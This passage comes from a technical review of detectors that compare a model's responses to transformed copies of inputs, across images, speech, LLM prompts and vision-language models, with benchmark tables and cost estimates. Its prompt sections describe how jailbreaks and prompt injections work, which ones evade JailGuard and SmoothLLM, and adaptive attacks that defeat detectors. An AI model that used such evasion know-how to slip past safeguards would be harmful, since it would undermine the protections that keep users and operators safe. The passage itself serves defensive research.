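The near-perfect result on scenery is surprising, since landscapes also have a clear top and bottom. When Gursoy and Mansard tested 16 detectors on a CIFAR-10 classifier, none scored above 0.916 on Places365. If the two image collections were cropped or resized differently, that could explain part of the gap, because a network that estimates scale and corner positions may be sensitive to this.

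Because this design needs no class labels, it also works when all normal images belong to a single class and softmax confidence is meaningless. *iDECODe* treated one CIFAR-10 class at a time as normal and the other nine as unfamiliar, using a network that predicted only which of four ranges an image's rotation fell in. The average AUROC was 0.912, or 0.908 with a single transformation, compared with 0.823 for Golan and El-Yaniv's detector. AUROC was 0.981 when cars were the normal class but 0.865 when airplanes were, perhaps because photographs show cars upright and airplanes at many angles.

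#### Attacks and sound

The same transformation network also detected attacks that targeted only the classifiers. With five transformations, its AUROC was between 0.950 and 0.966 for four attacks on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. These figures are hard to explain, because the network detected these faint perturbations far better than it detected CIFAR-100 images. The results were also nearly the same for FGSM and C&W, although C&W is designed to find much smaller perturbations. The way the attacked images were saved or loaded might have raised the network's error. Running unattacked images through the same steps would show whether it did.

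On sound recordings, *iDECODe* measured the stability of an ordinary classifier instead of training a network to recognize transformations. The results were weak even with twenty transformations, when the AUROC averaged 0.601 over four tests, compared with 0.553 for softmax confidence.

### Measuring the stability of an ordinary classifier

In 2026, Kalita and Singh tested their 14 CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images each from SVHN and CIFAR-100. They predicted beforehand that disagreement would not beat the Mahalanobis distance or an energy score on SVHN, or softmax confidence on CIFAR-100. Their combined label-and-confidence score bore out both predictions:

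| Score | SVHN (far-OOD) | CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Energy | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Labels and confidence combined, six views | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Labels and confidence combined, noise view only | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Embedding displacement, six views | 0.768 | 0.811 |
| Share of labels changed, six views | 0.684 | 0.725 |

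Embedding displacement was the best score against PGD but the second worst on SVHN, where it beat only the share of labels changed. On CIFAR-100 it beat only that score and the Mahalanobis distance. The noise view failed against PGD, but on SVHN it beat softmax confidence in 39 of 42 runs. A likely reason is that unfamiliar images often end up near a decision boundary, where faint noise can change the prediction, while PGD pushes images far from one. Kalita and Singh had not predicted this result, so it should be repeated on other data before anyone relies on it.

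Embedding displacement and label changes both worked less well on house numbers than on CIFAR-100, even though house numbers look less like the training data. This may be because blur and JPEG compression remove fine detail, and a smooth picture of a digit has little of it, so its views would be almost exact copies. Another possible explanation is the effect Kvinge and colleagues found, where networks look stable on images from a very different domain because they hardly respond to them. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but results for each view would help.

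#### Results on ImageNet

Gursoy and Mansard ran TriScore in the OpenOOD framework on five sets of unfamiliar images. Two count as near-OOD, SSB-Hard and NINCO. The other three count as far-OOD: iNaturalist (plants and animals), OpenImage-O (varied photographs) and Textures. Averaging their results over the four ImageNet networks gives:

| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Textures | Overall |
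|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon disagreement alone | 0.705 | 0.813 | 0.855 | 0.817 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.728 | 0.817 | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| TriScore | 0.722 | 0.828 | 0.903 | 0.870 | 0.862 | 0.827 |
| Margin over the next four classes | 0.742 | 0.833 | 0.898 | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.831 |
| CADRef | 0.738 | 0.860 | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.871 |

The overall figure weights the near and far groups equally. CADRef, the best of the 15 rival detectors, measures how an image's features deviate from those typical of its predicted class. CADRef and six other rivals beat TriScore overall.

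Disagreement alone did much better on unfamiliar images than on the ten attacks, where its AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.61, but it scored below softmax confidence on every set. The gap was only 0.003 on NINCO but about 0.05 on each of the far-OOD sets, whose images should be the easiest to recognize as unfamiliar. Kalita and Singh's combined score shows the same pattern. It trailed softmax confidence by 0.009 on CIFAR-100 and by 0.049 on house numbers, which should be easier to recognize as unfamiliar.

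Disagreement does improve detection when combined with other signals. An equal-weight average of TriScore's energy and boundary scores had an AUROC of 0.819, and including disagreement raised it to 0.829. It also reduced the share of normal images that the detector had to flag to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones, from 58.9% to 53.5%. But the margin score in the table, which is the difference between the largest logit and the average of the next four, did slightly better than the complete TriScore detector and needs only a single forward pass.

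Gursoy and Mansard found TriScore more competitive on a CIFAR-10 classifier. It ranked second of 16 detectors on Tiny ImageNet, which counts as near-OOD for that classifier, with an AUROC of 0.905. It also beat softmax confidence on house numbers (0.927 against 0.916), but did worse than softmax confidence on handwritten digits (0.915 against 0.940) and textures (0.880 against 0.891).

PRO, a related detector from 2025, searches for the small perturbation of each input that lowers an existing detector's score the most, instead of applying fixed transformations. It then uses that lowest score. In the same ImageNet tests, PRO averaged 0.838 on unfamiliar images, slightly above TriScore, and 0.635 on the ten attacks, slightly below TriScore's 0.658.

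### Choosing between three designs

A detector's requirements depend on whether it measures how stable an ordinary classifier's predictions are across transformed copies of an input, uses a network trained to recognize transformations, or measures how far the input's features lie from those of the training data.

A stability detector works with an existing classifier and needs only normal images to set its threshold. Its transformations should barely change the classifier's response to normal images, whereas transformation prediction needs transformations that a network can recognize in normal images. Mirroring suits a stability detector but is useless for prediction, since a mirrored cat looks like any other cat. A network can easily recognize that an image is upside down, but turning images over changes many classifiers' responses too much for a stability detector. Predicting rotations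 also works poorly on data with no natural orientation, such as microscope images of tissue.

Feature-distance methods use no transformations and take one forward pass, but the ones tested here need the training data during setup. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training features, so it has to store and search the features of the whole training set. These detectors tend to be strongest on far-OOD data. On ResNet-50, KNN had an AUROC of 0.971 on Textures but only 0.626 on SSB-Hard, where softmax confidence reached 0.721. They are also less dependable against attacks. Gursoy and Mansard found that, across the four ImageNet networks, the average AUROC of CADRef, KNN and another feature-based detector, ViM, was 0.26 to 0.28 lower on attacked images than on unfamiliar ones, compared with a drop of 0.17 for TriScore.

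For far-OOD images, feature distance is the most sensible starting point if the training data are available. Transformation prediction is worth trying if there are no class labels or if the unfamiliar images are likely to differ greatly from the normal ones. For near-OOD images, none of the three clearly beats a confidence or margin score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, similarly found that for convolutional networks, margin-based scores did best on near-OOD data, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the data grew more distant. On fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the leading detectors measure how poorly a low-dimensional summary of the training features reproduces the input's features.

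The ranking can also change when the architecture stays the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different methods. No detector was best for all of them. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to the original network's 76.2%, then declined slightly among more accurate versions. Training methods that blend images, such as MixUp and CutMix, seem to contribute to the decline by pushing features closer together. A team that retrains its classifier to gain a few points of accuracy should therefore test the detector again. None of the 21 detectors compares a model's responses to transformed copies, so it is unknown how much the training method affects disagreement between those responses.

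Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose a way to narrow the choice of detector without any out-of-distribution data. They measured how tightly a network's training features cluster by class and how well the clusters line up with the weights of its last layer, then used both measurements to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors. They built the predictor on the VGG-13 architecture and applied it to ResNet-18. The average shortfall between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than it was when using the strongest single detector throughout.

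### Building a near- and far-OOD test set

1. **Start with what the system is likely to encounter.** For a plant-identification service, near-OOD images could show species missing from its list, and far-OOD images could show pets, furniture and screenshots. The detector must not have seen any of them during training or threshold setting.

2. **Remove images that contain a known class.** The background of a street scene may include a car that the classifier was trained to recognize. If one in ten supposedly unfamiliar images is really normal, even a perfect detector will have an AUROC of about 0.95, and mediocre detectors will look closer to it than they are. The creators of NINCO inspected their images by hand for this reason.

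3. **Measure how near each set is.** Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do this with embeddings from the image-and-text model CLIP. They compute four distances between each candidate set and the normal data, then let a clustering algorithm sort the sets into groups. A simpler version uses just one of these distances: average the CLIP embeddings of each normal class, and find the angle between each candidate image and the nearest average. Three sizes of CLIP ranked the sets similarly on this measure, but gave unstable results for a distance based on the names of the classes. The measured groups do not always match the usual ones. House numbers came out as a middle group for CIFAR-10 and as far-OOD for Tiny ImageNet.

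4. **Include inputs to which the model may hardly respond.** Krumpl and colleagues add two categories to the usual near and far ones: extreme inputs, such as handwritten digits given to an ImageNet model, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures. These matter especially for disagreement, because a black frame stays black after mirroring, cropping or blurring.

5. **Prepare all images in the same way.** Use the same resolution, file format, compression and resizing method for normal and unfamiliar images. Otherwise the detector may pick up on the difference in preparation. A useful check is to pass some normal images through the preparation steps for the unfamiliar set and see whether their scores change.

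6. **Report each set separately.** An average depends on how the sets are grouped. In one of Gursoy and Mansard's ablations, disagreement has an AUROC of 0.787 if all five sets count equally and 0.779 if the near and far groups do. Either average hides the fact that SSB-Hard is much more difficult than iNaturalist. Give the softmax and margin results for each set as well.

Krumpl and colleagues also compare the unfamiliar images with correctly classified normal images and, separately, with misclassified ones. This is a useful addition to step 6, because a detector that only finds difficult images will distinguish unfamiliar images well from the correctly classified ones but poorly from the misclassified ones.

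### Why one threshold may not catch both

A single score can move in opposite directions for attacked and unfamiliar inputs, most clearly in Kalita and Singh's noise view. On the same networks, house numbers were less stable under noise than normal images (AUROC 0.910), but images attacked at 8/255 were more stable (AUROC 0.061). A detector that flags the least stable 5% of normal images can therefore catch at most 6.4% of those attacked images (0.061 divided by 0.95). Changing the threshold does not solve this, because the attacked images are nearly always more stable than the normal ones.

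Unfamiliar images may raise the score much less than attacks do. A threshold low enough to catch unfamiliar images will then flag many more normal images than one set for attacks.

A better arrangement is to give each problem its own score and threshold. A detector could flag an input if its embedding displacement is unusually high or its softmax confidence is unusually low. If each threshold allows 2.5% false alarms, the combined rate cannot exceed 5%. The confidence check needs no extra forward passes. On the CIFAR-10 networks, embedding displacement was the strongest disagreement score against PGD, and softmax confidence was one of the strongest scores on unfamiliar images, although Kalita and Singh did not test the two together. The pair would catch somewhat fewer attacks than embedding displacement alone at a 5% false-alarm rate, because each threshold would be stricter.

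Separate alarms also make it easier to choose a response. Low confidence with little disagreement between views suggests an unfamiliar or ambiguous picture, so asking for another photograph may be enough. High confidence with strong disagreement is more typical of an attack and may justify blocking the input. Neither alarm would catch a wildflower that every view confidently labels "daisy". Measuring the input's distance from the training features might catch it, but that would add a third threshold and reduce the number of false alarms each test is allowed.

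## Applying the method to sound, text and vision-language models

The five-step procedure carries over to other kinds of input, but the transformations and the comparison have to change. A recording played backwards is no longer the same sentence, and a written question has no equivalent of a light blur. The comparison has to change because an image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, whereas a speech recognizer outputs a sentence and a language model can produce an answer of any length.

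| Input | Changes that should preserve the task | What a detector can compare | Harmless reasons for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Resampling, coarser rounding, filtering | Transcripts | Background noise, a mumbled word |
| Prompt to a language model | Extra punctuation, synonyms, translation there and back | The meaning of the answers | An open-ended question, random sampling |
| Image given to a vision-language model | Small shifts, mild blur, contrast | Embeddings, similarity to fixed texts, or answers | A tiny or ambiguous picture |

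### Speech: comparing transcripts

Attacks on speech recognizers add faint noise to a recording, so that a person hears "this is no place for you" and the recognizer writes "hey google". To catch them, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe the recording and one altered copy, and flag the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. Their measure is the character error rate:

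$$\text{CER}(a, b) = \frac{\text{edit distance}(a, b)}{\max(\text{length}(a), \text{length}(b))}$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. "Call mom" and "call tom" differ by one substitution in eight characters, so the rate is 0.125. In the "hey google" example, where resampling brought back the original sentence, turning one transcript into the other takes 19 edits. The longer transcript has 24 characters, so the rate is 0.79.

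They tried five ways of making the copy:

- **Resampling** reduces the recording from 16,000 samples a second to 6,000 and fills in the missing ones by interpolation.
- **Rounding** stores each sample with 6 bits, which allows 64 levels.
- **Filtering** turns down frequencies far above or below the middle of the recording's range.
- **Mel inversion** measures the loudness in 80 frequency bands spaced to match human hearing, discards everything else and rebuilds a waveform from the measurements.
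- **Linear predictive coding** describes the speaker's vocal tract as a filter, and rebuilds the speech by passing random noise through that filter.

Each detector uses one of these and runs the recognizer twice. The table gives the AUROC on 100 short English recordings, with attacks on Mozilla's DeepSpeech recognizer. The limits in the last two columns are the largest change an attack may make to any audio sample, where sample values range from about -32,768 to 32,768.

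| Copy made by | Uninformed, aimed at a phrase | Uninformed, same noise for every recording | Informed, limit 500 | Informed, limit 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.31 | not tested |
| Rounding | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.11 | not tested |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.45 | not tested |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.21 |

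All five copies expose uninformed attacks. The attack in the third column is harder to detect because it only garbles the transcript, leaving it closer to the original sentence than an unrelated command would be. Hussain and colleagues also tested an attack designed to survive the echoes of a room. Rounding detected it with an AUROC of 0.93, and the other four transformations each reached 1.00. However, the attack produced its target phrase on only 47% of the recordings, so failed attacks may account for part of those scores.

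The informed attack searches for noise that makes the recognizer transcribe both the recording and its transformed copy as the target phrase. These two goals are compatible, unlike those in Kalita and Singh's informed test. The attack defeated resampling, rounding and filtering while keeping its changes within the first limit, and the transcripts of attacked recordings changed less under transformation than those of normal recordings.

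Mel inversion and linear predictive coding were much harder to defeat. At the limit of 500, no recording gave the exact target phrase both before and after either transformation. The attack defeated these two detectors only when the largest change averaged more than 2,000, over 25 times the change needed to fool an unprotected recognizer. Noise that loud is plainly audible, but this helps only when someone is listening.

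Hussain and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that an attack on a speech recognizer has to produce a whole phrase correctly from both the original and the transformed audio, whereas an attack on an image classifier only has to produce one label. The second is that the two stronger transformations keep mainly the information people use to hear speech, so the adversarial noise has to alter the speech sounds themselves. The first explanation applies equally to the three transformations that failed, so the second probably matters more.

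These results are promising, but they come from the detector's designers. At the limit of 500, the attack produced its target phrase on only 34% of the original recordings for Mel inversion and 43% for linear predictive coding, so the AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.94 include many failed attacks. A stronger attack might do better within the same limit. The results also don't extend to unfamiliar sounds, where *iDECODe*'s stability score was only modestly better than guessing.

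### Prompts: comparing answers

Attacks on language models come in two main kinds. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer the model was trained to refuse. A hijacking prompt, also called a prompt injection, hides instructions in material the model is processing, such as a line in a résumé telling a screening program to recommend the applicant.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, try to detect both by altering the prompt and comparing the answers:

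1. Make eight variants of the prompt.
2. Get the model's answer to each.
3. Turn each answer into a vector by averaging standard word vectors, and compute the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between every two answers.
4. Divide each answer's row of similarities by its sum, so that the row looks like a probability distribution:

$$Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_j S_{ij}}$$

5. Compute the KL divergence between every two rows, and flag the prompt if any value reaches 0.02.

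A single answer that differs enough from the others can cause the method to flag a prompt. Suppose seven answers are identical and the eighth has a similarity of 0.6 to each of them. The largest divergence is then 0.065, and the method flags the prompt. With a similarity of 0.8, the largest divergence is 0.012 and the prompt passes.

JailGuard compares the answers to the variants with each other and doesn't use the answer to the original prompt. Like pairwise dispersion on images, it can therefore miss an attack that fails on every variant. For jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues address this by flagging any prompt for which all eight answers are refusals. This rule doesn't cover hijacking, where a failed variant produces an ordinary answer. If all eight variants disabled the hidden instruction, the original prompt would pass and the instruction could still take effect.

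#### Choosing how to alter the prompt

JailGuard has 18 ways of altering an input, which Zhang and colleagues call mutators. Ten are for images and eight are for text. They tested the text mutators on GPT-3.5 with 4,000 attacks, half of them jailbreaks and half hijackings, and 6,000 harmless prompts. They checked beforehand that every attack worked. The false-alarm rates below follow from their published precision and recall:

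| Mutator | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replace random characters | 78% | 17% |
| Insert random characters | 70% | 11% |
| Delete random characters | 75% | 13% |
| Insert punctuation | 66% | 8% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 79% | 28% |
| Translate into another language and back | 83% | 21% |
| Targeted replacement | 84% | 19% |
| Targeted insertion | 79% | 12% |
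| Combination of three mutators | 86% | 14% |

The targeted mutators find the three sentences that contain the prompt's most frequent words and alter characters there five times as often as elsewhere. Many jailbreaks repeat the name and rules of an invented character, so these sentences often contain the attack. The combination creates each variant by targeted insertion, punctuation or translation, chosen at random with probabilities of 52%, 24% and 24%.

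No mutator suits every attack. Inserting punctuation rarely disrupts long jailbreak templates, but translating the prompt caught about 90% of them. Replacing words with synonyms caught 97% of the jailbreaks from one method that repeatedly rewrites its prompts, but it also caused the most false alarms.

The combination's overall accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 74.3% for the best competing method. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the combination using 70% of the same data. Attacks made up 40% of the test. If only one prompt in 100 were an attack, the same detector would raise about 17 alarms for each real one.

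GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. In a smaller test on 100 attacks, GPT-4o improved detection by 2% to 13%, depending on the mutator. That test included no harmless prompts, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate.

Eight variants take one to two seconds if the model processes them together. They used 3,600 to 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for), which cost about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices. Using more variants caught more attacks, and 32 variants caught all the attacks in a smaller sample. But accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 variants, because each extra variant also gave harmless prompts another chance to produce an odd answer.

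### SmoothLLM votes instead of flagging

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) also alters copies of a prompt, but uses the model's answers to choose a safer reply. It started from a type of jailbreak that adds a string of machine-optimized characters to a forbidden request. These strings are brittle, and on two open models, changing 10% of the characters in the string could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%.

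SmoothLLM changes random characters throughout each copy, because it can't know where such a string might be. It then checks whether more than half of the answers are jailbroken, and returns one of the answers from the majority side. If each altered copy independently defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the vote over $N$ copies returns a safe answer is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

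Voting over nine copies raises the chance of defeating the attack from 80% to 98% when $\alpha$ is 0.8, but lowers it from 40% to 27% when $\alpha$ is 0.4. Voting therefore helps only if most altered copies defeat the attack.

SmoothLLM averages over the responses to the copies, while JailGuard uses disagreement among them to detect attacks. If one copy in eight leads to a refusal and the other seven to a harmful answer, SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer, while JailGuard uses the refusal as evidence of an attack.

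When Zhang and colleagues used SmoothLLM as a detector, its best version caught 45% of their attacks and flagged 6% of harmless prompts. The test put SmoothLLM at a disadvantage, because that version looked for refusals and half of the attacks were hijackings, which usually don't produce refusals. Still, the method of comparing responses matters. When they kept JailGuard's variants but replaced its divergence score with SmoothLLM's vote, the share of attacks caught fell from 86% to 42%.

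Both defenses reportedly held up in their designers' tests against attackers who knew about them, but the record of image detectors is a good reason to treat such results as provisional.

### Why a paraphrase is riskier than a small rotation

Rotating by 2 degrees changes every picture in the same way, so checking a few hundred rotated photographs is a good guide to the rest. A sample of paraphrases is a weaker guide because paraphrases change the text by different amounts. A thesaurus or another model also has to produce a new paraphrase for each prompt, and the result may not keep the original meaning.

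In JailGuard's examples, some mutations change the meaning of the text. The synonym mutator turned "hypothetical story" into "supposititious fib". The translation mutator dropped a negation, turning a statement that a character would never say it can't do something into one about what "you can do". Changing one word can change the correct answer. If "list the countries without a coastline" becomes "list the countries with a coastline", the model should give a completely different list, and the disagreement is not evidence of an attack.

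Some tasks also depend on the exact wording. If a prompt asks the model to count the letters in a word, correct a sentence or explain a pun, replacing a word with a synonym may change the correct answer. Mirroring is similarly unsafe for images that contain digits or readable signs.

Changing characters at random avoids these errors but can garble the prompt. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that character changes work well against optimized strings but reduce performance too much on normal prompts, and proposes changes that preserve meaning instead. In JailGuard's tests, though, the two mutators that rewrite whole words or sentences had the highest false-alarm rates, while inserting punctuation, which leaves every word in place, had the lowest.

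Jailbreaks written in ordinary language can be harder to detect by paraphrasing than optimized strings. An optimized string depends on its exact characters, so a paraphrase can disable it without changing the meaning of the request. But a jailbreak that relies on a persuasive story may survive any faithful paraphrase, because the paraphrase tells the same story. Zhang and colleagues found that JailGuard tends to miss mildly harmful requests presented as fiction, such as one for a scene about smuggling valuables, because the model treats them as harmless and answers them consistently.

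### A baseline for answers that vary anyway

An image classifier normally gives the same output for the same image. A language model usually samples each word from the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Some of the disagreement between its answers to transformed copies of a prompt therefore comes from random sampling rather than from the transformations.

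JailGuard uses one threshold for every prompt, and Zhang and colleagues identify open-ended requests as the main source of its false alarms. For example, a request for group chat names produces a new list every time. Factual questions can also cause false alarms. When the question was whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, more than 70% of the variants led to the same answer, but a few led to answers that expressed the same core content in very different words. This raised the divergence to 0.11, more than five times the threshold.

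A detector can correct for this by also running the unchanged prompt several times:

$$D_{\text{excess}} = D_{\text{variants}} - D_{\text{repeats}}$$

Suppose the answers about group names have a divergence of 0.10 across eight variants and 0.09 across eight repeats of the same prompt. The alterations added only 0.01, so they had almost no effect. If another prompt has a divergence of 0.10 across variants and 0.005 across repeats, the alterations caused nearly all of the disagreement. Both measurements need the same number of answers, because the largest difference tends to grow with more answers.

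This doubles the number of answers the model has to write. Making the model always choose its most probable next word instead takes less computation and removes the random draws. But small changes to the prompt can still change an early word, and with it the rest of a harmless answer.

A detector could also avoid the problem by comparing the model's hidden states, the internal representations of each prompt that the model computes before choosing any word of the answer. Neither JailGuard nor SmoothLLM does this. Paraphrases differ in length, so the detector could not compare them position by position. It might instead compare the representation at the last token of each prompt. It would need calibration on paraphrases of harmless prompts to establish how much that representation normally changes.

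### Images given to vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text, so a detector can vary either one. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, from October 2026, varies the picture. Its method gives CLIP the original and three copies, altered by small shifts, mild blur and slight changes to properties such as contrast. The text stays fixed, with 70 general descriptions in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants.

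CLIP scores the similarity of each picture to each of 70 descriptions. The detector summarizes the results in 43 numbers, only two of which measure disagreement between the original and its copies. One is the average cosine similarity between the original's embedding and those of its copies, and the other is the average distance between their lists of similarity scores. A small neural network, trained on normal and attacked images, turns the 43 numbers into one score.

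Detectors trained separately for each attack had AUROCs from 0.91 to almost 1 across three image collections, three versions of CLIP and five attacks. Detectors trained only on PGD still scored at least 0.90 on the other four attacks. Softmax confidence was much less consistent, although it did better in six of the 45 combinations, all on Tiny ImageNet.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10 under PGD, a version using the groups of descriptions and the relationships between them caught 84% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Adding the two disagreement measures, which use the transformed copies, raised this to 92%. These measures were also the most useful single addition to the group statistics alone, but they account for most of the extra running time. The full detector takes 29 milliseconds per picture, compared with 13 for a version that uses only the original and 6 for softmax confidence.

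Attacks designed to evade the detector lowered its average AUROC to 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10. The detector still beat four detectors based on distances between embeddings, the best of which scored 0.69 and 0.75. These scores don't give the share of attacks that both fooled CLIP and went undetected, so the practical risk is hard to judge.

JailGuard also transforms the image when it protects a model that answers questions about images. On MiniGPT-4, its combination of rotation, blur and color reduction caught 88% of attacks and flagged about 21% of harmless inputs. Some of its transformations are strong, such as rotations of up to 180 degrees, which can make text in an image unreadable. This helps against attacks that write instructions into the image, but may also change the answer to a harmless question about a street sign.

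A detector can also vary the text. PIP, an earlier detector, gives the model an irrelevant question about the picture and examines the resulting attention pattern.

### CLIP defenses that repair the answer

Several defenses from 2026 compare transformed copies of an image without ever raising an alarm. They use the comparison to correct CLIP's prediction. One of them, MAC, comes from Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*. It works in four steps:

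1. Make several views of the picture with small geometric changes, color changes, blur and noise.
2. For each view, find a small perturbation that moves its embedding as far as possible from where it started. If an attacker pushed the image into a wrong region, this may push it out again.
3. Transform each view once more and measure how far its embedding moves. MAC applies the perturbation at nearly full strength if the movement is large and weakly if it is small.
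4. Average CLIP's scores over the corrected views.

On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, this method kept accuracy at 80.6% under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 26.3% for an earlier method that applied a similar correction to the original image alone. Accuracy on normal images was 90.9%.

The disagreement score from step 3 rose steadily on average on ImageNet as the attack's budget grew, whereas Kalita and Singh's combined label-and-confidence score fell on small networks. This suggests that a threshold on the disagreement score could detect attacks on CLIP. But the averages don't show how much the scores of normal and attacked images overlap, so the false-alarm rate could be high.

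*SS-TPT*, a second method by the same researchers (Kim and Um, 2026), needs more care to turn into a detector. It scores each view of an image in two ways. A view's stability is high if its class probabilities have a low Jensen-Shannon divergence from those of a slightly altered copy. Its suitability is high if its embedding lies close to those of the other views. The method then adjusts CLIP's text prompt for that image alone and gives the higher-scoring views more weight in the prediction.

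SS-TPT rescales both scores within each image so that the worst view gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the paper's ImageNet illustration, the original had the highest combined score when the image was normal and a score near zero when it was attacked. Because of the rescaling, a score near zero means only that the original did worse than its own copies, perhaps by very little. A detector would have to use the scores from before rescaling.

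*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) defends a model without comparing responses. It smooths the picture, shifts, rotates or rescales it slightly, and gives the model only the result, so it needs no extra forward pass. On a standard set of questions about photographs, an attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 76.4% to 30.3%. With SmoothShift, accuracy was 69.8% on attacked pictures and 75.7% on normal ones. These attacks were not designed to account for the defense, but Chen and colleagues report that it also helped somewhat against attacks that were.

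Repair is convenient for an honest user whose picture somebody else has altered, but the operator never learns of the attack. It also doesn't help when none of the available classes is right for the picture. A service could both repair and detect by comparing the model's answers to the original and repaired pictures, though this requires a second pass through the model. The large recovery in accuracy implies that repair would change many answers to attacked pictures, but setting a detection threshold also requires knowing how often it changes answers to normal ones.

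An experiment by Chen and colleagues helps with choosing views. Many vision-language models cut a picture into square patches before processing it, and those in LLaVA-1.5 are 14 pixels wide. In one example, shifting an attacked picture by 3 pixels, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the opposite edge, restored the correct answer, but shifting it by 14 pixels did not. A shift by a whole patch moves each patch to a new position without changing its contents, so the perturbation inside it stays intact. Attacks on two other models also regained much of their strength at shifts of one and two patch widths. A detector for such models should avoid shifts by whole patches, because they may leave an attack working on both the original and the copy.

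## Deciding whether the extra forward passes are worth their cost

A detector with K views runs the model K + 1 times on every input, although nearly all inputs are normal. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much compute and time the extra passes actually take and how much information they add to the original pass.

### What the passes cost

The number of passes is only a rough guide to the running time. Kalita and Singh timed their seven-pass detector on a laptop's graphics processor (GPU). It took 7.9 times as long as a single pass on VGG-16 and 15.2 times as long on MobileNetV2. They don't explain why the slowdown exceeds seven, but the likeliest reason is the work of making the views. If a pass takes time $f$ and making a view takes time $c$, the slowdown is

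$$\frac{7f + 6c}{f} = 7 + \frac{6c}{f}$$

On this reading, making a transformed copy took about 0.15 times as long as a forward pass on VGG-16 and 1.4 times as long as one on MobileNetV2. VGG-16 does roughly fifty times as much arithmetic per image, so a blur or JPEG compression adds relatively little to its running time. JPEG compression also usually runs on the CPU, and the GPU may have to wait for it. The relative slowdown is therefore likely to be worst for small, fast models, which people often choose because they need results quickly.

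TriScore ran faster than you would expect from its number of passes. It makes three forward passes and three backward passes, which compute gradients and go back only as far as a late layer. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark, Gursoy and Mansard measured 65.4 seconds for TriScore, including 3.3 seconds of setup, and 25.6 seconds for softmax confidence. TriScore took only 2.6 times as long, probably because both totals include work done only once per image, such as loading it.

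In the same benchmark, running time varied with the code even among methods that use a single pass. Three scores that each do a little arithmetic after the pass took 19.2, 25.6 and 26.9 seconds. GEN, which computes a generalized form of entropy, took 84.8 seconds because the code it runs after the pass is slow. A team should therefore time its whole pipeline, including the transformations.

Counts of arithmetic operations can mislead too. *A Few Large Shifts* lists 0.715 billion operations per image and 20.6 million extra parameters for BEYOND, the detector with a second encoder and 50 views. Each pass uses every weight at least once, so 51 passes through a network of that size need more than a billion multiplications, and the published count can't include them all.

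Even so, computing may cost less than false alarms. In the earlier example, where one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 95% of attacks, six views add about 63,000 passes for each attack caught. If a million passes through a small classifier cost a dollar, those passes cost about six cents, while the false alarms cost $263 at 50 cents each. Computing is a much larger expense for a large language model. JailGuard's eight variants cost about one cent per prompt, so checking 10,000 prompts costs about $100.

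### Latency, throughput and memory

Latency is how long one user waits for an answer, and throughput is how many inputs the system handles per second. The passes on the views don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process them together as a batch. Batching can keep latency low, but it doesn't improve throughput.

Suppose a GPU needs 4 milliseconds to start a batch and another 0.5 milliseconds for each image in it. One image takes 4.5 milliseconds, and an image with its six views takes 7.5, so the user waits about 1.7 times as long. If the service has enough traffic to fill batches of 64, each batch takes 36 milliseconds and serves 64 users, or about 1,800 per second. With six views per image, each batch serves only nine users, or about 250 per second. The added delay may hardly matter when traffic is light, but a service that fills its batches would need about seven times as many GPUs to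 handle the same traffic.

A service can also return the answer immediately and check the transformed copies afterward. This is fine for a photo search, where the service can withdraw a label a second later, but not for a door lock, because someone may already have opened the door.

Processing seven images in one batch takes about seven times as much memory for activations as processing one, though the images share one copy of the weights. Processing them one at a time avoids this increase, because the detector only has to keep the original's response. For ResNet-50's last representation, that is 2,048 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes.

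Some alternatives use much more memory. KNN searches the stored features of the training images, which for ImageNet would take 3.9 to 15.5 gigabytes, depending on the network. It makes only one forward pass, but it took 380.4 seconds on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. In the comparison by *A Few Large Shifts*, BEYOND's second encoder has 11.9 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-10 classifier it protects.

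### When a label can flip

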